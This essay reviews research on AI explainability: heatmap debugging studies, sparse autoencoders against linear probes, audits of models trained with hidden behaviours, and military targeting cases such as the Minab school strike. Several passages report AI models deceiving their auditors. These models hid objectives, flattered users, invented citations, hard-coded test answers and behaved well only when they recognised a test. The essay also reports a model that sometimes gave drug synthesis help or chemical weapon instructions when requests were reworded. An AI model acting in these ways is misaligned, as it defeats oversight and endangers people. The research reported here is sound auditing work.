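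Explanations seldom reached the people whom the models affected. The explanations often conflicted with what subject experts believed, sometimes because the model had picked up an accidental pattern. An engineer could use that conflict as a clue, but it would have confused a customer. Some explanations were also too slow to compute while a customer waited, or could have leaked private data.

These interviews are good evidence of who used explanations but not of who benefited. Engineers may have been the main users only because the explanations were not fit to show anyone else. One researcher said explainability was "strongly advised and marketed by higher-ups", and in some organisations it became a formality.

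*Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) tested how well data scientists used interpretability tools. The researchers gave 11 employees of a large technology company a set of census records and a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They had deliberately put faults in the data. For example, they had changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, the average age in the data, as poorly designed software might do when ages are missing. This made the model's predictions jump at 38.

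Only four of the 11 questioned this jump. Another participant said of the chart, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Four problems were built into the data, and participants noticed them 11 times out of a possible 44, even though any expression of doubt counted. They did better on two more general questions, including whether a model trained on data from 1994 would still work. Their average confidence that they understood the charts was 5.6 out of 7.

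Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. Some saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. This group had less confidence in the model but rated it no less ready to deploy. About two thirds of all participants gave it a high rating for deployment.

The choice of model made a clearer difference. Half of the participants worked with SHAP scores for an opaque model. The rest had a generalised additive model, which adds up one curve for each feature, so people can plot and read each curve directly. The two models were almost equally accurate (90.4% and 90.7%), but participants read the additive model's charts more accurately and with less effort. For tabular data like this, using a readable model was simpler than explaining an opaque one, but engineers who work with images or language don't yet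 have that option.

Neither study included a group that worked without a tool, so the results don't show whether the tools helped or hindered. But they are evidence against the idea that technical training protects people from misreading explanations.

*Explainability for Embedding AI* (Weber, 2025) reports a similar result with less experienced participants. Twenty-one people, two thirds of them computer science students, used SHAP and LIME to check a model that predicted house prices in California. Weber had planted two faults. He had overwritten the local median income in a quarter of the records for expensive houses and swapped the labels for longitude and the number of households. The swap should have looked odd, because the explanations then ranked latitude as very important and longitude as hardly important. But only two people found a fault using SHAP, and one using LIME. Most still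 liked the tools and felt they understood the model.

Professional developers might have done better than students. In another of Weber's surveys, half of the experienced developers expected explanations to help them find faults, while the beginners were doubtful or unsure. Weber thinks explanations may mostly help experienced people confirm what they already suspect. That would still be useful, as it was with the hospital tag, but a developer who already suspects something can often test it directly.

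### Faults that heatmaps miss

Heatmaps reveal some kinds of fault much better than others. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell birds from dogs, using pictures in which every bird was in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The network learned the backgrounds so well that it could sort empty skies from empty forests with 97% accuracy. All the attribution methods they tried gave weight to the background, so an engineer could have seen the fault in the heatmaps.

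They then trained the network on ordinary pictures, a tenth of them mislabelled. This time they compared the heatmap for a mislabelled picture with the heatmap for the same picture in a network that had learned its correct label, and the two looked nearly the same. As with the husky and the flute, the same pixels can matter to both a right label and a wrong one.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The testers saw pictures, predictions and heatmaps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each model for sale. They gave the model that relied on backgrounds a median rating of 2 or 3, depending on the type of heatmap. Most noticed that the heatmaps highlighted the wrong part of the picture, but some recommended the model anyway. They rejected the model trained on mislabelled data more firmly, with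 medians of 1 or 2, mainly because they could see that its predictions were wrong. For that fault, checking the predictions was simpler and more effective than checking the heatmaps.

The 2022 experiments were a harder test because they included cases where engineers don't know what cue to look for, as often happens in practice. Adebayo and colleagues trained models to rely on a tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. Heatmaps highlighted the tag or stripes in images that contained them, but gave no clear sign of a problem with the model when the images lacked the cue. Heatmaps hardly helped with the blur, even when the researchers knew it was there, perhaps because a blur has no outline to highlight.

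In a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, participants rated whether they would recommend a model. Those who had not been warned about possible cues gave the faulty models a median rating of 3 if they saw explanations and 4 if they saw only predictions. The explanations raised some doubt, but not enough for people to reject the models. Among participants who had been warned, only those using TCAV rejected the faulty models, with a median rating of 2. TCAV measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user supplies, so someone has to think of a cue before TCAV can test for it.

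Explanations were least reliable at revealing the cues that engineers most need help finding, the ones they haven't thought of. This weakens the claim that engineers gain most from explanations. An engineer who already suspects a cue hardly needs a heatmap, because she can paste the cue into some images and measure its effect. She has a better chance of finding an unsuspected cue if she starts from a wrong output, as in the arthritis example, because the image that produced the error probably contains the cue that caused it, while a random sample of images may not.

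*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this result, arguing that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown cues. But engineers can still miss information that an explanation contains, as the data scientists who overlooked the false ages did.

### Sparse autoencoders and the probes they had to beat

A language model's faults can be harder to see than a tag in the corner of an image. A model might flatter its users, or favour one country when it discusses foreign policy, without any single word in the input causing it. Some engineers have therefore tried to find out what the model represents internally.

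As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A sparse autoencoder is another network that learns to rebuild this list from a few entries in a large dictionary of patterns, which researchers call features:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i \, d_i$$

Here *x* is the list of activations, *d*ᵢ is the pattern for feature *i*, *f*ᵢ is the strength of that feature at this point in the text, and *b* is a constant. Training penalises both errors in the rebuilt list and the number of features in use, so nearly all the strengths are zero at any one point. People or other AI models then label each feature based on the texts that activate it most. Ideally, every feature would match one concept, and an engineer could see which concepts were active when the model made a mistake.

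In a 2025 exercise, Anthropic researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide this objective when questioned. Four teams that did not know the objective then investigated the model, and three found it. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) lists the extraction of a hidden goal among the successes of sparse autoencoders. Anthropic's exercise seemed to show the promise of internal analysis, but with only four teams and one model, it can't show how much any particular tool contributed, because the teams also differed in skill and luck. Anthropic also couldn't repeat the exercise with the same teams, because they already knew the answer.

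In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported tests of whether sparse autoencoders were better than a simpler method at detecting harmful requests to a chatbot, including requests that used tricks to get round its safeguards. The simpler method was a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and raises an alarm if the total is high. It learns the weights from requests that people have labelled as harmful or harmless.

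On requests with new tricks, the linear probe ranked a random harmful request above a random harmless one about 99.9% of the time. A detector that used about 20 of the autoencoder's features fitted the training data well but did worse than the probe on these requests, partly because the autoencoder lost some of the relevant information when it rebuilt the activations. A detector that used a single feature could not even fit the training data. Smith and colleagues had expected the autoencoder to do better on unfamiliar tricks, because they thought a detector that used only a few meaningful features, such as danger or violence, would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

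The autoencoder did help in one way, by exposing a flaw in the data closely resembling the hospital tag. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks. When the researchers checked their data, they found that the harmless set contained questions, while all the harmful examples were instructions. A detector trained on that data could have learned to spot punctuation. The researchers removed this and other formatting differences before the main comparison, so the linear probe benefited from the autoencoder too.

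They were not sure they would have noticed the problem otherwise, but they also pointed out that other researchers had found similar faults by simpler means. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reports that simple methods could match sparse autoencoders at finding accidental patterns and poor-quality data. Adding sparse autoencoders to a set of standard detectors did not consistently improve results. *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, by the same team, says that promising results misled the researchers several times. Whenever they tried hard to find a strong simple method, the autoencoder's advantage disappeared.

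More recent evidence suggests that the features themselves may be part of the problem. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data from features they had chosen, so they could check which ones the autoencoders recovered. The autoencoders recovered only 9% of them. Features may be easier or harder to recover from real language models, but nobody has a list of a real model's true features to compare with.

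The evidence isn't all negative. *Methodological disaster zone* mentions a dispute about steering, where researchers change a model's activations to change its behaviour. One paper found that simple methods outperform sparse autoencoders at this, and a reply argued that autoencoders can do better. Smith and colleagues didn't think sparse autoencoders were useless, but decided to give them less priority because tasks where they beat simple methods should have been easier to find if autoencoders were a big step forward.

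By the end of 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made this lesson a general policy. The team stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and now judges a method by whether it helps with a specific task. Its researchers start with the simplest methods, such as asking the model, reading its written reasoning or training a probe, and try something more complex only if these fail. They still recommend sparse autoencoders for discovering things nobody thought to look for, but collecting examples works better when researchers already know what they want to study.

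A linear probe can flag a request as probably harmful without showing the engineer why. This suggests that some jobs for which people wanted explanations, such as monitoring for misuse, may not need them.

### Searching 56 models for hidden behaviours

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) turned the hidden-objective exercise into a repeatable test. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests. Half of the models learned the behaviour from conversations that demonstrated it, and half from documents that described it. The researchers then trained all the models not to confess.

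An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, took the place of the human teams. It could chat with each target model and use one additional tool. It then made ten guesses about the model's hidden behaviour, and succeeded if any of them was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times on each target model with each tool. The table shows some of the results.

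| Tool added to ordinary chat | Uses the model's internals | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Model continues plain text, with many varied prompts | No | 58.0% |
| Model writes the user's messages, with many varied prompts | No | 53.2% |
| Model continues from a forced opening, with many varied prompts | No | 51.6% |
| Summaries of an automated safety audit | No | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

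The best tools did no more than make the model produce varied text. Sheshadri and colleagues had another AI model write the prompts. When the agent had to write them itself, the same three techniques worked no better than ordinary chat.

Tools that used the model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest targets, which had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession. On models with the tougher training, these tools lowered the rate by between three and four percentage points. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model.

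There were individual successes. Some of the models argued against AI regulation whenever a specific law came up. On one of them, the agent found this behavior in one of 16 attempts with ordinary chat and in eight of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which pointed to features about AI governance and criticism of government. An engineer who compared only these two options could overrate the autoencoder, because two of the tools that simply prompted the model in varied ways succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts.

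The agent also failed to use good clues. One model cheated at programming tasks by hard-coding the answers to the tests. The autoencoder gave a useful hint by highlighting features about the format of competition problems, but the agent responded with general questions about puzzles and code. It never formed the hypothesis that the model was cheating, so it couldn't test it. Sheshadri and colleagues call this kind of failure a gap between the tool and the agent, and expect that it may narrow as agents improve.

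A skilled engineer, or a stronger agent than Haiku 4.5, might well have learned more from the same clues. But these models may have been unusually easy to study with internal tools, because researchers had deliberately trained each behaviour into them, and such narrow training tends to leave clear traces in a model's activations. A behaviour that emerges by itself in ordinary training could be harder to find.

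### Internal analysis before a release

Internal analysis has made a clear difference at least once before the release of a major model. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the rate of misaligned behaviour in its standard tests dropped unexpectedly to 0%. This result was less reassuring than it looked, because the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well when it recognised one.

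Anthropic's researchers calculated the difference between the model's activations on two prompts that differed in whether the situation looked like a test. They subtracted this difference from the model's activations while it took the tests. This partly suppressed the model's awareness of being tested, and it misbehaved about 8% of the time. The result was more realistic than the one Anthropic got by watching the model's behaviour without changing its activations.

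This method is also much simpler than a sparse autoencoder, which didn't do any better. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) uses the case to argue for simple methods that researchers can check against a concrete goal. The researchers could interfere with the model's recognition of a test without understanding how that recognition worked. Here, engineers benefited more from access to the model's internals than from an explanation of them.

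The 8% figure needs some caution, because changing a model's activations can cause bad behaviour as well as reveal it. In Sheshadri's experiments, models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they did not have. Google DeepMind calls this a core difficulty for such work. One reasonable check would be to subtract random patterns of the same size and see whether the model misbehaves as often.

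Anthropic found most of the problems described in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report published with the model in February 2026, by watching what the model did. In the main audit, AI agents ran about 2,400 investigations of each model in the comparison. Other agents followed up on suspicious findings and discovered that the model usually refused direct requests for help with making illegal drugs but sometimes complied if the request used molecular formulas. In a small trial where it could use office software, the model wrote instructions in a spreadsheet for making mustard gas. Engineers can use these findings to decide which requests to include in the next round of training, without needing an explanation of the model's internals.

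The same card also shows a limit of watching behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute found that Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested in 2.3% of interactions, compared with about 11% for its two predecessors. But when the Institute showed it two conversations and asked which was a test, it was right 80% of the time, compared with 62% and 72% for the older models. Someone who read only what the model wrote during the tests would have thought it was less aware of them, when it was better at recognising them. Here a direct question was enough to reveal the difference. If a model learned to hide its ability from such questions too, engineers would have much more reason to look inside it.

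Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview gives internal analysis a larger role, with a chapter on the model's internals that includes large-scale monitoring of activations during one stage of training and an analysis of overly aggressive actions. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of these methods, Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two thirds of the way through the network, and its features had labels such as "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion". Anthropic then used gradients to estimate which features had influenced a particular action.

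Google DeepMind still recommends sparse autoencoders for finding faults in a new model, since nobody can list them all in advance. A feature labelled "avoiding suspicion" could direct engineers to one worrying transcript among millions. But the label comes from the texts that activated the feature most, so it may not fit that transcript. Karvonen's experiments give another reason for care, since internal tools did not improve predictions about what would change a model's behaviour. Engineers can test the label by suppressing the feature and rerunning the model on the same task. They can also ask another AI model whether anything in the transcript looks suspicious, which costs far less than training an autoencoder.

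## At which point in a system can an explanation still change the outcome?

The engineers in these examples had time to act on what they learned because they were working before a release or after a fault. Once a system is in use, an explanation can prevent a mistake only if it comes while someone can still intervene. In war, people may have only seconds to stop a strike, and they cannot undo it afterwards.

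The International Committee of the Red Cross and the US Department of Defense both treat explainability as a factor in the responsible use of AI in weapons. Wood thinks they expect too much of explainability, because explanations do little for the soldiers who use a system between its design and its repair. He considers each stage and each kind of weapon separately, and some of his arguments are more convincing than others.

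### Weapons with little or no AI

An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Many contain no AI. For example, anti-radiation missiles home in on signals from radar stations and jammers, and some anti-tank munitions find heavy vehicles by their sound or by vibrations in the ground. Wood considers explainability moot for these weapons, and trivial for those with simple AI, because people can already follow what the program does.

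"Moot" is a little too strong. "This missile homes in on radar signals" fully explains how the missile chooses a target, and the explanation is useful because a soldier who knows it can work out that the missile might also target the radar at a civilian airport. But Wood is right that such an explanation doesn't require a research programme.

He adds that opacity can be harmless even in advanced systems. In DARPA's AlphaDogfight trials, AI pilots beat human pilots at several aspects of close air combat. Nobody can fully explain why such an AI pilot turns left at a given moment, but a dogfight between fighter jets carries little risk of attacking a civilian by mistake.

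This is the most dated part of the argument. In 2024, Wood expected much of the AI in current and near-future military systems to be simple, but in the war on Iran that began in February 2026, American forces used a complex system, Palantir's Maven Smart System, to find and prioritise targets. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026) describes AI-enabled systems that combined hundreds of intelligence sources into target recommendations, with Anthropic's language model Claude as an additional reasoning layer within Maven.

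### Advising, recommending and executing

Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that debates about "military AI" go wrong because the term covers so many different systems. They want people to specify, among other things, whether a system's role in a decision is advisory, recommendatory or executory. On the plainest reading, an advisory system supplies information, a recommendatory system proposes a target or action, and an executory system carries out the action. The examples below are theirs, sorted according to that reading.

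| Role | Example | When an explanation can still change the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory | Primer's software, which translates and summarises Russian speech | Until someone treats the summary as an established fact |
| Recommendatory | Israel's Gospel, which proposes buildings and infrastructure as targets | Until a person approves the strike |
| Executory | South Korea's Cheongeom anti-tank missile, which can lock onto a fixed target by itself in an emergency | Before launch, or afterwards for the next launch |

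Wood and colleagues point out that an advisory system can make the same mistakes as a system that nominates targets, with equal severity, even though the advisory system may seem the safest of the three. A mistranslated conversation can lead to the same strike as a bad recommendation, and the mistranslation may be harder to notice because people at later stages see only the summary.

These roles relate to the distinction between people in, on and off the loop. Advisory and recommendatory systems keep a person in the loop, at least formally, because a person makes the decision. An executory system may have a supervisor who can override it (on the loop) or no supervisor (off the loop).

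Human control over a weapon can also change during a mission. Ukrainian firms sell modules that let a drone complete its attack if jamming cuts the link to its operator. An operator relying on the drone's explanations would stop receiving them just as the drone began to act alone.

### When nobody is there to read the explanation

Wood claims that explanations have no value during a mission for systems off the loop, because there is nobody to read them. He also thinks people couldn't review the system's likely reasons before launch, because its decisions may depend on details that nobody can know in advance, such as the angle of approach, the light and the temperature. A complete list of possible reasons would be too long to use, and a shorter one would leave out cases that might matter.

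The number of possible cases grows quickly with the number of conditions a decision depends on. Ten conditions with four possible values each give 4¹⁰, or about a million, combinations. Someone who reads 100 explanations before launch has covered about one combination in ten thousand.

This is a good argument against listing explanations case by case, but people can learn more general facts in advance. If snow is one of the four kinds of weather, the sentence "the detector fails in snow" covers a quarter of the million combinations, and a commander can decide not to launch in snow. In Rieger's experiments, a warning of this kind improved performance, though the participants were supervising a process rather than launching a weapon. Wood could fairly reply that soldiers can learn about snow from tests, without knowing why the detector fails.

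Explanations can also be useful after a mission. Wood accepts that a record of the system's reasons would make troubleshooting faster, which could prevent errors in later missions. If 50 drones share a fault, operators could use the log from the first mistake to justify grounding the other 49, though this would be too late for the people the first drone hit. A drone that explodes on its target also destroys its log unless it has already transmitted it, and jamming may prevent that.

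Wood's claim about the mission itself assumes that a person has to read the explanation. Another program could read it in a fraction of a second. For example, a drone's detector could produce a heatmap each time it marks a vehicle, and a monitor could cancel the attack if most of the bright pixels lie outside the vehicle. Strictly speaking, the heatmap would be a signal to a machine rather than an explanation, but it could still change the outcome.

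Such a monitor would have caught the tank classifier that relied on the clouds. It would not catch the farm truck with the bright cargo bed, because that heatmap is in the right place even though the label is wrong. It would also cancel some correct attacks. Suppose the detector makes 1,000 marks, of which 40 are wrong, and the monitor cancels half of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones. It prevents 20 mistakes and cancels 48 correct attacks. A military that wanted to protect civilians might accept this tradeoff, and Wood assumes that armed forces acting in good faith will prefer missed targets to mistaken ones.

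A monitor may not need the explanation, though. Engineers could first try something simpler, such as cancelling the attack when the image looks unlike anything in the training data. The linear probe outperformed sparse autoencoders at detecting harmful requests, which is a reason to expect the simpler check to work better in some cases. So "no value" is too strong in principle, but it remains unclear whether a monitor that reads explanations would be worth having in combat.

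### When someone is there but has little time

People in or on the loop can at least read an explanation, and Wood's objection here is practical. A short explanation may leave out the factor the AI got wrong, while a long one takes time a soldier in combat doesn't have and may require an engineer's training to understand. Extra information can also overload people who are already making decisions quickly, which cancels its benefit.

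Wood's example is the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser with an advanced combat system called Aegis. In 1988 its crew mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter jet and shot it down, killing 290 people. Wood argues that engineers could probably have made Aegis explainable, but he blames the disaster on poor cooperation between the crew, the system and other units, not on the crew's failure to understand the system's inner workings. He thinks better communication would have prevented the attack.

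The argument suits a ship's crew who believe a fighter is approaching. It is less convincing for a building, which doesn't move and which planners may select days before an attack. The harder problem with such a target is often that the mistake happened long before anyone saw a recommendation.

### From a database entry to a missile

In simplified form, a targeting chain has five stages. A database stores what is known about a place, and a detector labels objects in new images of it. Data fusion software combines these labels with other reports. The system recommends targets, and people approve or reject them. An explanation covers the stage its designers built it for.

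| Stage | A possible mistake | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Stored intelligence | The entry for a building is years out of date | The date of the entry, or a recent photograph |
| Detector | It labels a farm truck as military | A heatmap, if the bright pixels are obviously wrong |
| Data fusion | It counts two reports from one informant as independent | A list of the original sources |
| Recommendation | It ranks a site highly because of a wrong entry | The facts behind the ranking, with their dates and sources |
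| Approval | A reviewer assumes that someone else has checked | A record of who checked what |

The heatmap is useful in only one of these rows. Even a perfect explanation of the detector would not help a reviewer notice that a database entry is outdated.

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab. An outdated entry seems to have been a main cause of the strike, one of the worst American mistakes in decades. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children, while O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) gives 156, including 120 children. The United States had not publicly accepted responsibility when the Los Angeles Times published its account in September, and the Pentagon had not released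 its findings by 26 November. Much of what follows comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously.

The school stood on land that had been part of a military compound, and the main intelligence database still classified the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images suggest that builders had walled the school off from the base by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls beside a soccer pitch. One American analyst noticed the changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main database.

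Before the war, the site went into Maven under its old classification, along with other potential targets, and became a recommended target for the first day. Maven cut work on target lists from hours to several minutes. Some staff at US Central Command (Centcom), which carried out the attack, expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information, although it isn't clear why. The officials blamed the old intelligence, the hurry, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI.

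Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. This is compatible with the officials' account that people relied on Maven to catch such deficiencies.

An explanation of Maven's recommendation might have read "recommended because this is a Revolutionary Guard naval facility". That would have accurately described why the software made the recommendation, but it would have been wrong about the building, and a reviewer would probably have found it convincing. It could not have included the analyst's note from 2019, because an explanation covers only what went into an output, and the note was in another system. But it could have included the age of the entry. A reviewer who read "classified as military, last confirmed in 2015" (an invented date) might have asked for a new photograph.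 Adding the date would have made the explanation useful without requiring an XAI method.

There may also have been more time to check targets than the pace of the first day suggests. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, but planners had chosen many of them beforehand. If carefully checking a fixed site takes ten minutes, checking 1,000 takes about 167 hours, which is two long working days for ten people or a month for one. According to the Los Angeles Times, the Pentagon had cut Centcom's team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody from the team reviewed the Minab site. It is unclear whether a review would have raised doubts about the school, but the shortage of time came partly from decisions about staffing and deadlines.

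After the strike, Palantir added a feature to Maven that automatically rechecks the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies or reasons to disqualify it. A person familiar with the work said it had already caught some anomalies. The feature checks the first stage of the chain without relying on anyone at the last stage to read an explanation and become suspicious.

### A rough limit on what one explanation can prevent

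Three things have to go right before an explanation prevents a mistake. The mistake has to be visible at the stage that the explanation covers, the reader has to notice it, and there has to be a way to intervene. The share of mistakes prevented is therefore at most

$$\text{share visible} \times \text{chance of noticing} \times \text{chance of still intervening}$$

where each chance applies only to the mistakes that got past the previous step. With invented but not unreasonable values, this gives 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.06, or 6%. Even this is generous to the explanation, because the reader might have noticed some of the mistakes without it. It also ignores any correct decisions that the reader wrongly reverses.

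| | Visible | Noticed | Can still intervene | Prevented, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30% | 50% | 40% | 6% |
| The reader never misses a visible mistake | 30% | 100% | 40% | 12% |
| The explanation arrives earlier | 30% | 50% | 80% | 12% |
| It covers a stage with more of the mistakes | 60% | 50% | 40% | 12% |
| It arrives earlier and covers that stage | 60% | 50% | 80% | 24% |

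A perfectly clear explanation would only double the original 6%. Moving a mediocre explanation to an earlier stage, where more of the mistakes are visible and people have more time to act, could quadruple it. In the experiments with doctors, factory workers and online volunteers, people could always overrule the AI, so the third factor was 100%. Those results will therefore overstate the benefit wherever people have less time or authority to intervene.

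If the explanation had covered only a detector, the first factor would have been zero for the school in Minab, and improving the other two could not have made up for that.

### Working backwards from a recommendation

The order in which people receive information may matter too. *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, 2023) describes a decision as a loop in which a person observes a situation, interprets it, decides and acts. An AI that makes recommendations takes over the first two steps. The person joins at the third, when the AI has already presented a conclusion, and has to work backwards to see how the explanation fits it.

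Suppose a planner looks at a satellite image of a building with painted walls and a soccer pitch. If someone asks what the building is, the planner may well say it looks like a school. But if the screen already labels it a Revolutionary Guard facility, the same planner may assume the pitch is for soldiers.

This is plausible, but Srivastava and colleagues did not test it directly. In each of their two experiments, 90 people recruited online played the commander of a spacecraft orbiting Mars and decided whether to land a probe. At the start, some of them saw information about the weather, the satellites and the angle of entry. Everyone then saw charts of the proposed landing and recorded a decision before seeing the AI's recommendation, which they could follow or ignore.

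In the second experiment, the AI was right only 60% of the time and failed in particular weather. When it was wrong, people who had seen the background information were less likely to end up agreeing with it (p = 0.0006). They still did so roughly 40% of the time, and they reported more effort and mental demand.

The comparison group never saw the background information, so the experiment can't show whether it works better before a recommendation than after one. The information also included the weather that made the AI fail, and the software correctly marked whether the conditions were risky. Participants had no time limit. The results are good evidence for giving people the facts of the case that the AI's recommendation alone didn't show. The claim about working backwards is still an argument, although it fits the finding in *To Trust or to Think* that people accept fewer wrong answers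 from an AI when they have to start thinking before they see its answer.

### Moving judgement and verification upstream

If late explanations achieve so little, it makes sense to do more of the checking earlier. The law of war may even require this. Article 57 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions obliges those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. In *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, Wolf (2025) argues that this duty covers every stage of the process, but that legal discussion of these systems has concentrated on the human operator, who comes near the end.

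Wolf's stages begin with the legal decision that a class of people or objects is a lawful target. Armed forces then choose a method for sorting people or objects into targets and non-targets, choose the features to sort them by, and do the sorting. Finally, they must find the right person or object. Carelessness at any stage can waste the care taken at the others. Wolf imagines officers who gather good evidence that a factory is military, then order pilots to attack from so high that they hit a similar civilian factory instead.

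Wolf illustrates the stages with Lavender, an Israeli system that +972 Magazine described in 2024. The magazine reported that Lavender gave most residents of Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Lavender reportedly proposed those above a threshold as targets, and an operator then checked only that the person was male. Israel disputes the account, and Wolf does not assume it is accurate.

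According to Wood and colleagues, frequent changes of address were among the features that raised a person's score. Suppose an operator saw the explanation "high score because of frequent moves". The explanation might be entirely faithful to the system, but many civilians move often in a war. The operator could reject one proposal at most, and only with enough time and authority. Someone choosing the features could use the same explanation to remove that feature for everyone.

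Checks have drawbacks at every stage, since they can slow an operation down, use up staff time and let real targets escape. Wolf reads "feasible" to mean that states must take a precaution when its benefit to civilians outweighs its military disadvantages. Early checks should often meet that standard, because correcting one database entry protects people in every later plan that uses it.

Michael Santoro goes further in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, arguing that the last-minute human override is least reliable in war, where people most want it. Suppose intelligence links a threat to a white van, and a soldier sees one. The colour means little, so the soldier has to judge by the van's movements, the time of day and how close it is to known threats. Santoro says that if such cues are systematic enough to guide a soldier, engineers can build them into a model. Otherwise,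 the soldier is relying on intuition under stress.

Someone also has to decide how many innocent vans the system may flag in order to stop a dangerous one. If ten vans in 1,000 carry explosives, one setting might flag nine of them and 50 innocent vans, while a stricter setting might flag seven of them and ten innocent vans. An explanation of why the system flagged a particular van doesn't help a soldier choose between these settings, and different soldiers would choose differently. Santoro wants political and military leaders to make this choice in advance, through doctrine and rules of engagement. Operators would then watch for signs that the whole system was going wrong instead of second-guessing each decision.

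One objection is that combat is too unpredictable for rules written in advance. Santoro replies that a situation too new for a model trained on extensive data will probably be too new for a tired soldier as well. But his argument applies only if the operator knows no more than the system, and operators often know more. A soldier near the van may see children getting into it. In Minab, the school operated openly and an analyst had recorded the changes to the site, so people had information that the database lacked. A human check can be valuable because it adds information, even if the person is worse than the machine at weighing the same evidence.

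Upstream mistakes also spread further, because a badly chosen setting affects every van, not just the one a soldier misjudges. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that small flaws in these systems' design can easily have outsized effects, because the systems do so much of the work of turning intelligence into recommendations. Larry Lewis, who advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, said that in his experience civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. AI that copies the existing process could make the same mistakes faster.

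People therefore have to keep checking the information that goes into even a well-designed system. Santoro's operators, watching for unusual patterns, would probably have missed the entry for the school, because it was one old record among more than 1,000 targets and the system's behaviour would have looked normal.

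## Does an operator need to know why a system acts, or only when it fails?

An operator watching for failures has to know how the system behaves when it works properly. Wood thinks this is most of what an operator needs. If soldiers know when a weapon works and when it doesn't, and act on that knowledge, they can use it responsibly without being able to explain what it does. Soldiers already learn their weapons this way, and nobody expects them to design or repair the weapons too. Wood first argues this for simple autonomous weapons, then extends it to opaque AI. He grants that knowing why a system picks its targets might help people learn its limits faster, but he thinks they can learn those limits without knowing why.

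Wood expects an operator to predict only how a system will respond to a given situation. He discusses a United Nations report by Arthur Holland Michel, which imagines a drone mapping a network of tunnels. Nobody can say in advance exactly what the drone will do, because nobody knows what is in the tunnels. Wood replies that the same is true of a soldier sent into them, and even of a simple program that always gives the same output for the same input. The operator needs to know what the drone will do if it meets a flooded passage, for example, and can know this without knowing whether there is one.

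### The dog handler and the animal psychologist

Wood compares an opaque AI system to a combat assault dog. Nobody can read the dog's mind, but a well-trained dog is predictable most of the time, especially to its handler. The handler also knows which situations make it misbehave and can keep it out of them. An animal psychologist may be better at explaining what drives dogs, even this one, but Wood expects the handler to be much better at predicting what it will do next. He wants armed forces to assign a dedicated handler to each opaque AI system, or small group of linked systems, and ideally to train handler and system together.

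His other example is his own dog, Buddy. Wood can tell apart at least six kinds of sniffing. Buddy sniffs one way when there might be food and another way when he knows there is food and wants to get to it before Wood does. In the second case Wood has to leash him immediately, since some human food can kill a dog. Wood could tell a stranger that this kind of sniffing is faster and more frantic, but the stranger would have to ask, "Faster and more frantic than what?" Wood also responds to cues that he can't put into words.

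The example doesn't quite support Wood's conclusion. He defines most of the kinds of sniffing by the reason for them, and he says that the reason determines what he has to do. So a good handler does know, at least roughly, why the dog is acting. He has worked it out from the dog's behaviour, without any account of what is happening in its brain. An explanation means little to someone who, like the stranger, doesn't know what is normal. That is a good argument for giving people experience before explanations, but it doesn't show that experience makes explanations unnecessary.

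The comparison with the psychologist has a similar weakness. The handler has spent years with the dog and the psychologist hasn't, so the handler would probably do better whether or not explanations are useful. It would be fairer to compare two handlers with equal experience, one of whom has also learned the psychology.

Wood accepts that dogs and AI systems differ in many ways. For one, an army can install the same detector on a thousand drones, so handlers can pool what they learn, but a fault none of them has noticed is present in all thousand drones. People also have a fair idea of what might upset a dog, such as hunger, fear or a loud noise, but it is much harder to guess that an X-ray classifier will go wrong because of a tag in the corner of the image.

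### Mistakes that people can anticipate

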